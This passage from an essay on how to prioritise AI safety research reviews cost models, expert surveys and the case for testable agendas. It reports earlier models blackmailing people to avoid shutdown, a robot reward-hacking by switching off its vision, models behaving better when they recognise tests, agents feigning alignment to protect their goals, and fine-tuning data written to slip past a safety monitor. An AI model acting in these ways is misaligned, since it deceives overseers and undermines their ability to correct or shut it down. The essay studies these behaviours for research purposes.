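Jones's model also appears to undercount costs. At the baseline, Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth 0.4 years' GDP. The cause seems to be that the equations, in the March 2025 version, include the results of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Under Jones's test, some spending is worthwhile if the product of effectiveness, the number of years and the value at stake exceeds 1. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the cost covers all ten years, the factor of ten drops out, the product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same model, so they would have the same error.

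Cost per life saved provides a check. At the baseline, with a US GDP of about $31 trillion, the first $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about one in nine million. Among 340 million Americans, that is 38 lives saved in expectation, at $26 million each, well above the $10 million at which agencies value a life. The spending passes this check if the initial risk is 5 percent, which Jones reports as the median answer to one question in a large survey of AI researchers, because the cost per American life then falls to about $5 million. It passes by a wider margin if it protects all 8 billion people alive and the government values their lives too. Far more spending may well be justified, but the argument needs one of these further premises, and the claim that it holds for most plausible inputs is much weaker than the simulations suggest.

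Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, accepts that society should invest significantly against the threat and asks how much governments are willing to pay. She compares it with asteroids, which can also kill people everywhere. She roughly estimates that US work on detecting and deflecting asteroids cost $3 billion and cut the ten-year chance of a strike that would wipe out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000. That would save about 4,000 lives in expectation at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of respondents thought NASA should not do this work.

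Chevalier's figure doesn't refute Jones, who asks what governments should spend. But it shows that a decision made without a formula can still imply a price for a life, and that this price can be far from the official one. She suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or may not share Jones's necessary assumption that extinction is the sum of individual deaths. Countries can also free ride. A seat belt protects the person who pays for it, whereas a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that spend nothing or gain from racing ahead.

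She also notes that asteroid deflection is a much better defined technology than anything available for AI. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by flying a spacecraft into it, so an engineer can say roughly what additional spending would achieve. In Jones's model, $\xi$ has to stand for a mixture of research agendas, regulation and whatever else might help, and few people are available to carry them out. If fewer than 10,000 people work on AI risk, $310 billion a year comes to more than $31 million each, so the money would have to bring in many new people and build new institutions before it could reduce the risk by the amounts he assumes.

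## Rating research areas by expert survey

Formulas like Cotton-Barratt's and Jones's need a figure for tractability, and one way to get it is to ask researchers in the field. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical work on AI safety and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, most of whom had written papers chosen as examples of the areas. Fifty-three people answered between December 2024 and March 2025, about half of them academics.

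Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated the areas within them. For each area they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
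- Tractability: a further targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress on those challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each area and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are the top five areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
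|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing models for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of their situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
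| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Model organisms ranked 22nd, with a promise score of 15.7 from 14 raters. Decision theory and rational agency, probably the area closest to the shutdown problem, ranked 53rd with a score of 11.84.

The score has no separate term for neglectedness and doesn't need one, because respondents rated what another $10 million would achieve on top of an area's existing funding.

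The scale is a bigger problem. A 5 for importance means the respondent is sure the risk would fall significantly, however large the fall. If solving one area would prevent a single $10 billion accident and solving another would prevent human extinction, both could still score 5. So the survey can't measure the large differences in importance that make the three-factor formula useful.

### How stable the ranking is

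Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average importance would have been 4.33 and its promise score 18.42, which would have put it sixth. Six of the top ten areas have only three or four importance ratings.

An area's rank can remain uncertain even with more raters. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or unmeasured capabilities, more than rated any other area, and they agreed with each other unusually well. The area's promise score is 18.59. If we treat the sixteen as a random sample of experts, the margin of error is about 1.6 either way, and scores from 17.0 to 20.2 cover third to fifteenth place.

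The areas also had different judges, because people rated only their own fields. Someone who rated the forecasting of new abilities may never have rated the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Nothing therefore corrects for one group being more generous than another, or more enthusiastic about its own subject.

An average can also hide disagreement. Twelve experts rated the tractability of building AI systems that engineers can formally verify to be safe. Their ratings averaged 3.33 with a variance of almost 3, which on a five-point scale is possible only if many of them chose 1 or 5. The experts were divided over whether the agenda is a very good use of $10 million or a waste of it, so a funder would be wrong to read 3.33 as lukewarm agreement.

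O'Brien and colleagues also published a list of the 15 most promising areas, which they said includes only those that average at least 4 on both questions. But the eleventh and twelfth score 3.86 and 3.5 on tractability. If we apply the rule strictly, communication protocols and the alignment of models with several sets of values replace them.

The survey report emphasizes that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions, and calls this broad optimism. But respondents rated about ten areas each. If each area had only a one in three chance of getting those scores, someone who rated ten would give them to at least one area about 98 percent of the time, which matches the survey's result.

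### What $10 million over two years leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues count eight areas that respondents thought highly important but not tractable at this scale. Their results table shows a ninth, iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones), with a smaller gap between importance and tractability.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise |
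|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Securing the hardware and software supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Encrypting weights and managing the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that shields data while it is in use) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
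| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |

The definition of tractability puts long projects at a disadvantage. If an agenda needed $60 million and eight years, with nothing to measure until the sixth, even an expert who thought it the best in the field would have to disagree with the statement about tractability. If the question had offered enough money and time for access control to earn a tractability score of 4.25, as several leading areas did, its promise score would have been 20.19 and it would have tied for third place instead of ranking 44th.

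O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the disadvantage and suggest larger programmes over two to five years for the security areas. That is a sensible guess, but a low tractability rating is a reason to run a larger programme only if the respondent thinks the work needs more money or more time. The respondent may instead think that nobody knows how to start, or that companies already spend so much on the work that $10 million would make no difference.

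They advise funders with smaller budgets to support tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight and testbeds for groups of interacting agents. They describe these areas as underfunded relative to the risk, though the survey didn't ask how much money any area receives. Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people can't easily check themselves. The survey's highest-ranked area under that heading, in which models debate each other in front of a human judge, came only 32nd. They may have been thinking of agent monitoring, which came fourth, when they recommended oversight tools.

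### The 2026 security agenda

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to measure cost as well. They drew up a list of projects from interviews, and 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to it at a workshop and rated the importance of each. Seven other experts then rated how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for serious existing efforts on each project. With 68 projects on the list, the team calculated

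$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The $+1$ stands for the new project itself. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. This is a rough measure of neglectedness because it counts a large government programme and a small laboratory the same.

The team also replaced the ratings from 1 to 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording the experts had seen beside each number. The table lists the five highest scores on importance, then the five highest on cost-effectiveness.

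| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of intelligence on threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Hub of security documents and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |
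| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for elite red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Recommendations for responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Risk-management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |

The projects that score highest on importance are mostly government action and difficult engineering, while the most cost-effective are mostly documents, such as standards, playbooks and an agreed set of terms. Confidential computing scores almost five times as high on importance as the resource hub but about a hundred times lower on cost-effectiveness, so estimates of effort and existing work affect the cost-effectiveness ranking far more than importance does. A funder could follow that ranking without disagreeing with the importance ranking. The hub is a good place to start, but it would probably cost little, and the funder would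 soon have to move on to something harder.

Stretching the importance scale solves the problem that O'Brien and colleagues had, since an expert can now mark one project as ten times more important than another, but it also lets a single vote change the rankings a lot. With a panel this small, the deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 can only come from four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the strategy would have fallen from first place to seventh. The figures for confidential computing are consistent with four 5s and seven 4s. On the original scale, confidential computing therefore averages 4.4 and the deterrence strategy 4.0, so which ranks higher depends on how much more a 5 is worth than a 4.

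Auditing protocols are the only project whose raw scores are in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. They came second for cost-effectiveness, but the team left them out of the published list of cost-effective priorities because they were already on the importance list. The team mentions the omission in an appendix, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that auditing protocols did best on the two measures together.

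Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, two of them as founders with equity. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They say both companies could gain if others adopt the recommendations. Irregular's staff also helped design the method. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, which match services Irregular sells, received two of the three highest scores for cost-effectiveness.

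This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because other experts supplied the ratings, and RAND, the research organisation that co-produced the agenda, had independent reviewers look for bias. But the authors' teams wrote the first list of projects, chose the scale and counted the existing efforts. They could count only public work, and much commercial security work is private, so projects close to it probably look more neglected than they are.

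### Two authors' ratings, with reasons

The people who propose the agendas can also rate them themselves, which takes much less work. Hendrycks and Woodside did this in 2022, in a series of posts on what they called pragmatic AI safety. They gave twelve areas between one and three marks for importance, neglectedness and tractability.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
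| Making models averse to gaining power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Finding hidden, triggered behaviour ("trojans") | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency (interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
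| Machine learning for better political decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperation between AI systems | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve areas have full marks for importance, and most of the differences between areas come from neglectedness. Hendrycks and Woodside did not multiply the marks, but doing so puts power-aversion, honesty, moral decision-making and cyberdefence in a tie for first place. Hendrycks and Woodside were working on power-aversion themselves.

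Their ratings are easier to dispute than the survey's because each rating comes with a reason and each area with a list of criticisms. They give transparency the lowest mark for tractability because, they write, the field had missed goals it set itself, such as finding a function that another person had planted in a model. A reader who knows of a later success can change that mark and leave the others alone. Respondents to the 2025 survey rated interpretability somewhat higher, but the ratings varied by type of work. Checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, while analyzing features and circuits (the parts of a network that seem to carry out particular functions) ranked 60th, with raters sharply divided.

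Hendrycks and Woodside also considered whether progress in each area would make AI systems more powerful, and they included only areas where researchers could avoid such capabilities externalities. Neither survey question covers this, but one respondent warned that capability advances enabled by the top-ranked area could offset its safety gains.

In the end, Hendrycks and Woodside declined to single out one area above the rest, because they wanted researchers to spread their efforts.

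### Agreement without a ranking

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. A committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song drafted it from existing reports and research agendas, then revised it after comments from the participants. It sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, but does not score or rank the topics. It marks some topics, such as methods for verifying systems, as areas of mutual interest, where rival companies and countries would lose little by sharing results.

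The 2026 edition, which followed a second conference in May, comes closer to setting priorities. It moves society's resilience to AI failures and misuse from a subsection to a fourth main heading, and it identifies three needs as critical after the past year's events: dealing with growing misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and overseeing systems that can resist oversight. It also names the most urgent research in each of seven policy areas, including cyberattacks and child safety. But it still doesn't rank these areas or estimate what progress in any of them would cost.

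Leaving the topics unranked makes it much easier to get more than 100 people from competing companies and governments to sign the same document. A funder who has already decided to work on misuse can use the document to find topics and to argue that few experts would call them worthless. But it gives almost no help to a funder with $10 million who must choose between two of its topics, because it doesn't show which one the participants would drop first.

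The 2026 edition describes the science on child sexual abuse material and similar abuse as fairly mature, with the adoption of existing methods as the main obstacle. If so, a grant for new research there would probably achieve less than a grant for getting companies to use those methods, a difference that a rating of importance alone would not show.

### What a funder can do with the scores

Large gaps in the 2025 ranking are probably informative. The last of the 76 ranked areas, the study of how training algorithms search for good solutions, had a promise score of 4.67. Even if all three raters had given it one more point on both questions, it would have ranked outside the top sixty. So a funder who knows little about the field could reasonably read proposals from the top twenty areas before those from the bottom twenty, but would need other evidence to choose between the third and the fifteenth.

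A result is also more credible if different methods produce it. Confidential computing scored high on importance and middling on tractability in the survey, and high on importance and very low on cost-effectiveness in the security agenda. Preventing models from copying themselves out scored similarly in both. Some people may have taken part in both exercises, but the two teams used different questions, scales and formulas, so their shared conclusion that this work is important and will be expensive doesn't depend on either team's method alone.

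O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because too few people rated them, so a missing score doesn't mean that experts rated an area low. The excluded areas include all those in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list. The survey closed in March 2025, so its ratings of neglected or fast-moving areas may already be out of date.

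An area's score also cannot justify a particular grant. A weak team can propose a poor experiment on monitoring agents, and a strong team can have an unusually good idea in an area that averaged 3. Once a funder has a proposal, the team's record, the method and the budget are better evidence about it than its area's average score.

Finally, the scores aren't enough to decide how much to spend. A promise score of 20 doesn't mean twice the good of a score of 10, and a whole field could score highly and still be a worse use of money than something outside it. To set budgets from the ratings, somebody has to decide what each point is worth in lives or dollars, and that decision can change which project comes first, as the security agenda's importance scale shows.

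## The case for starting with what can be tested now

When experts rate a problem's tractability, they are guessing how research on it will go. If researchers can already run experiments on the problem, they can soon start to replace the guess with results. This is one reason to start with such problems even when others look more important. People who favour testable agendas also expect measurable problems to attract more researchers, and they expect methods that work on present models to carry over, at least in part, to later ones.

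### Why quick feedback matters

A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, measuring whether it worked and correcting it. To see how much its speed matters, imagine a team that removes a share $c$ of a model's remaining faults in every cycle. After $n$ cycles, the share still left is

$$(1-c)^n$$

A team that removes 20 percent of the remaining faults every month has 0.5 percent of the original faults left after two years, while a team that removes half of them every year has 25 percent left, even though each of its cycles achieves more. Real faults differ in how hard they are to remove, so no team would get down to 0.5 percent. But the calculation explains why researchers value an experiment they can repeat next month.

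### The argument since 2016

Ten years ago, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that accidents could be discussed without such scenarios, and that relying on them made the discussion speculative and imprecise. They proposed five problems they considered ready for experiments and illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot.

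- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should not throw away things that people want, but it can't ask about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
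- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The discussion of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes design mistakes that researchers can find with a simple robot, long before anyone builds a powerful system that contains them. One way to discourage side effects is to penalise the robot in proportion to the distance $d(s_t, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_t$, and its starting state, $s_0$, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not a safe baseline for a robot that is holding a heavy box. A spinning fan also causes trouble, because it counts as constant or as constantly changing depending on how the designers describe the room.

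Amodei and colleagues expected the five problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable and autonomous. They were betting that a problem studied in a cleaning robot would remain recognisably the same in a much more powerful system.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided small test environments for several of the problems. Standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designers cared about. This was expected because the algorithms had no way to handle such gaps, but the results gave later researchers a baseline to improve on.

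Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 list with turning philosophical worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda. They counted 2,874 papers purely on safety in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. That count is consistent with the claim that measurable problems attract researchers, but it is weak evidence, because companies also had commercial reasons to want reliable systems and work on robustness was under way well before 2016. Roytburg and Miller also report that critics use "safetywashing" to describe treating benchmark scores as a substitute for ethical standards, a criticism that applies to any agenda chosen because it is measurable.

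In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside limited their list of twelve areas to problems that researchers could study by experiment. Elsewhere in the same series of posts, they argued that researchers who begin by assuming a superintelligence can hardly tell whether they are making progress, because nobody knows what kind of system it will be. A good metric gives researchers feedback and lets other people work on the problem and compare their results. Safety research also has to go through many steps in sequence, from noticing and defining a problem to finding a way to measure it, trying solutions and refining them. It therefore has to start early, and researchers can only start it on systems that exist.

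They also answered the worry that a powerful system would exploit any remaining flaw. They wrote that the probability of a catastrophe is continuous, so raising reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is highly valuable even though it guarantees nothing. This is persuasive for failures that occur at a steady rate, because the improvement cuts that rate to a tenth, but less persuasive if a system can look for the remaining flaw, because the failure rate in tests is then a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

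Jan Leike has given the most optimistic recent version of the argument. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said that the field had a real approach to the problem that it could iterate on. He also argued that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging an answer is easier than producing one. He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and in January 2026 he reported in *Alignment is not solved* that iteration was working.

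His main evidence comes from automated auditing. One model puts another in a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a lot better aligned than the two models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

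Researchers found one fault, trained against it and measured the result within a few months. Earlier models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, an example of what researchers call agentic misalignment. Leike's colleagues wrote some example responses, practice scenarios and data for the model that scores answers during training. Leike wrote that the rate of agentic misalignment was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Earlier in 2025, he had been nervous enough about such problems to write an internal memo, which he later said had not aged well.

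Leike calls the auditing measure very imperfect. His team used it to decide what to fix, so some of the improvement may be limited to the faults the auditor looks for. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the final model recognised them less often and misbehaved less. Leike's best guess is therefore that test recognition explains only a small part of the progress, though he doesn't vouch for other companies' models. Because he was assessing his own employer's products, audits repeated by an outside team with its own scenarios would add a good deal to the evidence.

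### What model organisms can teach

Auditing works best on faults that a model already shows, while model organisms let researchers get feedback on faults that haven't yet appeared on their own. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news analysis from early 2026, lists questions that model organisms help answer: whether researchers can produce a given kind of misalignment at all, how hard that is, and how well the available remedies work. Developers have less reason to fear that a fault will arise by accident if it takes great effort to produce, but they should expect it in ordinary training if a few examples are enough to cause it.

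*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether developers can predict from training data alone that a model will turn out misaligned. It builds on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The team fine-tuned each model on 32 datasets. Ten of them each contained 1,000 examples of a particular failure, all bad but written to get past a safety monitor. Six were harmless controls, each with 1,000 checked questions and answers on a subject such as astronomy or music theory. The team made the other sixteen by adding bad examples in controlled proportions to two real collections of training data.

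If forecasts are right for both the ten targeted datasets and the sixteen mixed ones, developers could screen data before paying for a training run. If they are right only for the targeted datasets, the method probably recognises artificial examples and would be little use to a company with real data. If they are wrong for both, developers still learn that they have to test models after training. The mixed datasets can also show roughly how much contamination it takes to corrupt a model.

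The six controls test for false alarms. If all 26 contaminated datasets produced misaligned models, a forecaster that always predicted misalignment would be right 81 percent of the time and wrong only on the controls. Six is a small number for this test, since a forecaster that wrongly flagged three in ten harmless datasets would still have about a 12 percent chance of passing all six.

Model organisms can also show whether a training method makes things better or worse. Consistency training rewards a model for giving answers that agree with one another, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports tests of it on four kinds of organism. In one, the planted fault is a tendency to agree with users. In the training data, the user always gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model could learn either to confirm correct answers or to agree with whatever the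 user says, because both rules fit the data equally well. At test time a user gives a wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6), and the model's reply shows which rule it learned.

For each organism, the team needs a set of test prompts and a way to judge whether each reply is misaligned. They can then measure whether consistency training raises or lowers the share of misaligned replies. If an organism misbehaves on 40 percent of 400 prompts before training, the standard error of the difference between the rates before and after is about 3.5 points, so a change of ten points in either direction would be clear. A fall would point to a possible remedy, while a rise would give developers reason to avoid a method they might have adopted because it sounded safe. As the study's title indicates, consistency training can make misalignment worse.

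How much researchers can learn from a model organism depends on how they made it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) object that most researchers check only whether the planted behaviour is present. They also want evidence that the organism has kept its general abilities and that its outputs and internal activity still look natural. When they planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left the models closer to the originals than ordinary fine-tuning on examples did. If a crude training method leaves obvious traces, a technique that seems to detect the fault may only be detecting those traces, and even a clear result may not apply to faults that arise by themselves.

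### How researchers make a problem do-able

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied cancer laboratories and found that scientists do a lot of work to make problems testable, whereas the argument so far has treated testability as a property that a problem either has or lacks. Her 1987 study described how scientists construct "do-able" problems, for which they can bring together money, laboratory space, staff, skills, materials and an audience that wants the result. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, published the following year, showed how an entire field did this.

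Until the mid-1970s, nobody had the tools to test theories of cancer at the level of genes. Molecular biologists then developed ways to cut, copy and read DNA, and over the next few years turned these techniques into recipes that others could follow. Separating pieces of DNA with a centrifuge had required "golden hands", as Fujimura puts it, and few researchers attempted it until standard equipment became available. Walter Gilbert, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA, tested how easy the method was by having a student who had never used it try it. The student worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months. By 1986 machines could do this kind of work routinely.

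Proponents of the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing "oncogenes" made their research problems easy for other laboratories to take up. They published lists of open questions that those laboratories could answer with tools they had or could buy cheaply, and they gave away the DNA probes needed to find the genes. One laboratory had a technician working full-time on filling requests until it handed its stocks to a non-profit collection. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may come from relabelling existing projects, since the category was new in 1983, but funding for genetic manipulation in cancer research as a whole also grew almost twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

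A low tractability score may mean only that nobody has built the tools yet. Hendrycks and Woodside gave power-aversion a lower tractability score partly because it relied on sequential decision-making, which was less developed than other areas of machine learning. Companies now routinely train models to act as agents, so that obstacle is smaller than it was in 2022. A funder who backs only high-scoring areas would miss the chance to fund tools that make low-scoring areas more tractable.

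In AI safety, researchers have made several problems testable in this way. Leike names three tools: automated auditing, automated red-teaming (simulated attacks by AI systems), and a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR. The last of these applies to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a system that is smarter than they are:

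$$PGR = \frac{\text{strong model taught by weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model gets 60 percent of questions right, and a strong model gets 90 percent after training on correct answers but 75 percent after training on the weak model's answers, then the weak model's answers recovered 15 of the 30 points between the weak model and the strong model's best score. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore one half. This measure gives small teams a number they can try to raise, which makes a vague worry about supervising superhuman systems easier to study.

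| Problem | What made it testable | What researchers need to know already |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects and reward hacking | Small grid environments | Which behaviour is unsafe |
| Supervising a stronger model | Performance gap recovered | The correct answers |
| Alignment of released models | Automated auditing | What misbehaviour looks like in a transcript |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | Automated red-teaming | What counts as a successful attack |
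| Misalignment caused by training data | Fine-tuned model organisms | Which fault they planted |

In every row, the test works because somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. Progress has been slower where nobody can. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of a good answer, and made little progress. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labelled answers don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods have nothing to improve.

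Fujimura's history also shows how a field can choose do-able problems for poor reasons. By 1984, she writes, researchers were joining oncogene work mainly because so many others had. A tumour virologist told her that funders would not support a scientist who said to expect no progress for five years. Oncogene research also had its own version of the problem with model organisms. Tumour virologists had found viral genes that caused cancer in cell cultures and laboratory animals, but at the time no one had traced a naturally occurring tumour to those genes.

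### The transfer assumption

The case for testable agendas depends on an assumption about transfer: what researchers learn from systems they can check must hold, at least in part, for systems they cannot. The earlier formula for feedback shows what happens if it fails. Let $v$ be the share of faults that the tests can detect. Then the share left after $n$ cycles is

$$(1-v) + v(1-c)^n$$

If the team with monthly cycles has tests that detect only 70 percent of faults, it still has 30 percent of its faults after two years. The slower team would have only 25 percent left if its tests detected every fault. Further cycles hardly help the faster team, because its tests can't detect almost all of the faults that remain, and it may believe that it has nearly finished.

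Testable work can still be the better choice when its results are unlikely to transfer to future systems. Suppose one agenda has a 60 percent chance of solving its problem on present models, and another, aimed directly at future systems, has a 5 percent chance. If the two solutions would be equally valuable on future systems, the first agenda is better as long as its solution has more than about an 8 percent chance of transferring. Critics who say such work avoids the real problem would dispute that the solutions are equally valuable, and may also put the chance of transfer below 8 percent.

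Leike expects transfer mainly because nobody has to make the whole jump at once. He argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves, and that they will be able to read and understand what such a model does. He expects the path there to consist of many small improvements, with safeguards that change along the way. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, has written, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover. He argues that no single model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress has been smooth.

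Small steps help only if researchers notice when a method stops working. A method with a 90 percent chance of still working on each new generation of models would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten generations without repair. If researchers can see each failure and fix it, the method can last much longer. So the disagreement is mostly about whether researchers will still be able to see the failures.

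Leike himself doubts that they will by default. In January 2026 he described alignment work as still "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman and people could read and understand their outputs. Researchers rely on that understanding when they write training data, read transcripts and judge progress. Once models do things that people can't follow, he expects the work to feel like trying to improve a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and considers it unsolved.

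Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, develops the same point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he would expect the field to succeed if it only had to train away faults that people can easily detect. But he thinks the evidence so far doesn't rule out a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme, because researchers have met only the easy versions of its main difficulties. People can still check what models do, so they haven't yet had to supervise a system without knowing the right answer. In early 2024 he named three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, and the table compares his estimates with what he thought had happened since.

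| Route to misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His assessment in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning favours a misaligned persona (a character the model adopts) | 10–15% | Has happened, but only with personas that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Barely encountered, still the most worrying |

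He gives a new figure only for the least likely of the three routes, so in his view the good news of the past two years is least relevant to the routes that worried him most. He expects misaligned personas to become harder to detect. The ones seen so far, such as those that resorted to blackmail, seem to him to come from fiction about AI, and they often state their bad intentions in their written reasoning. A more capable model could instead act as it imagines a real superintelligence would. If that persona did better at difficult tasks, training would favour it, and it might hide misalignment well.

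The third route is training on tasks such as running a business for a long time, where acquiring money and influence helps. Hubinger argues that enough of this training would produce an agent that pursues long-term goals. Most such agents would have a reason to pretend to be aligned, because pretending protects their goals from being changed. Since pretending also earns good scores, training on results would not push the agent towards different goals, and no quick test of behaviour would reveal the problem.

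In a reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a commenter disputes the claim that little evidence has come in on the hard parts. The commenter argues that the way developers built today's systems has already shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation, and that turning a mostly benign model into a dangerous one would take a great deal of selection in training. This is evidence about the models developers are starting from, and it counts for less if they do much more training on long real-world tasks, because Hubinger's worry is about what such training selects for.

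Hubinger still wants researchers to run experiments, and to make the hard parts testable, much as Fujimura's biologists did. He recommends interpretability because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned without getting better at hiding its thoughts, so researchers could still get feedback after behavioural tests fail. He also wants model organisms with faults that only interpretability can detect, so that teams can practise finding and fixing them while they still know what the faults are. He wants to study long-horizon training this way next, and thinks this has only just become possible.

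## The case for starting with the hardest part of the problem

Hubinger wants researchers to find ways of testing the hard parts of alignment. Other researchers think those parts should already be the field's main business, and they blame the habit of choosing work by what people can test today. Their argument begins with a point about plans. If a plan succeeds only when all its steps succeed, its chance of success is a product:

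$$Pr(\text{plan}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds, given that the steps before it did.

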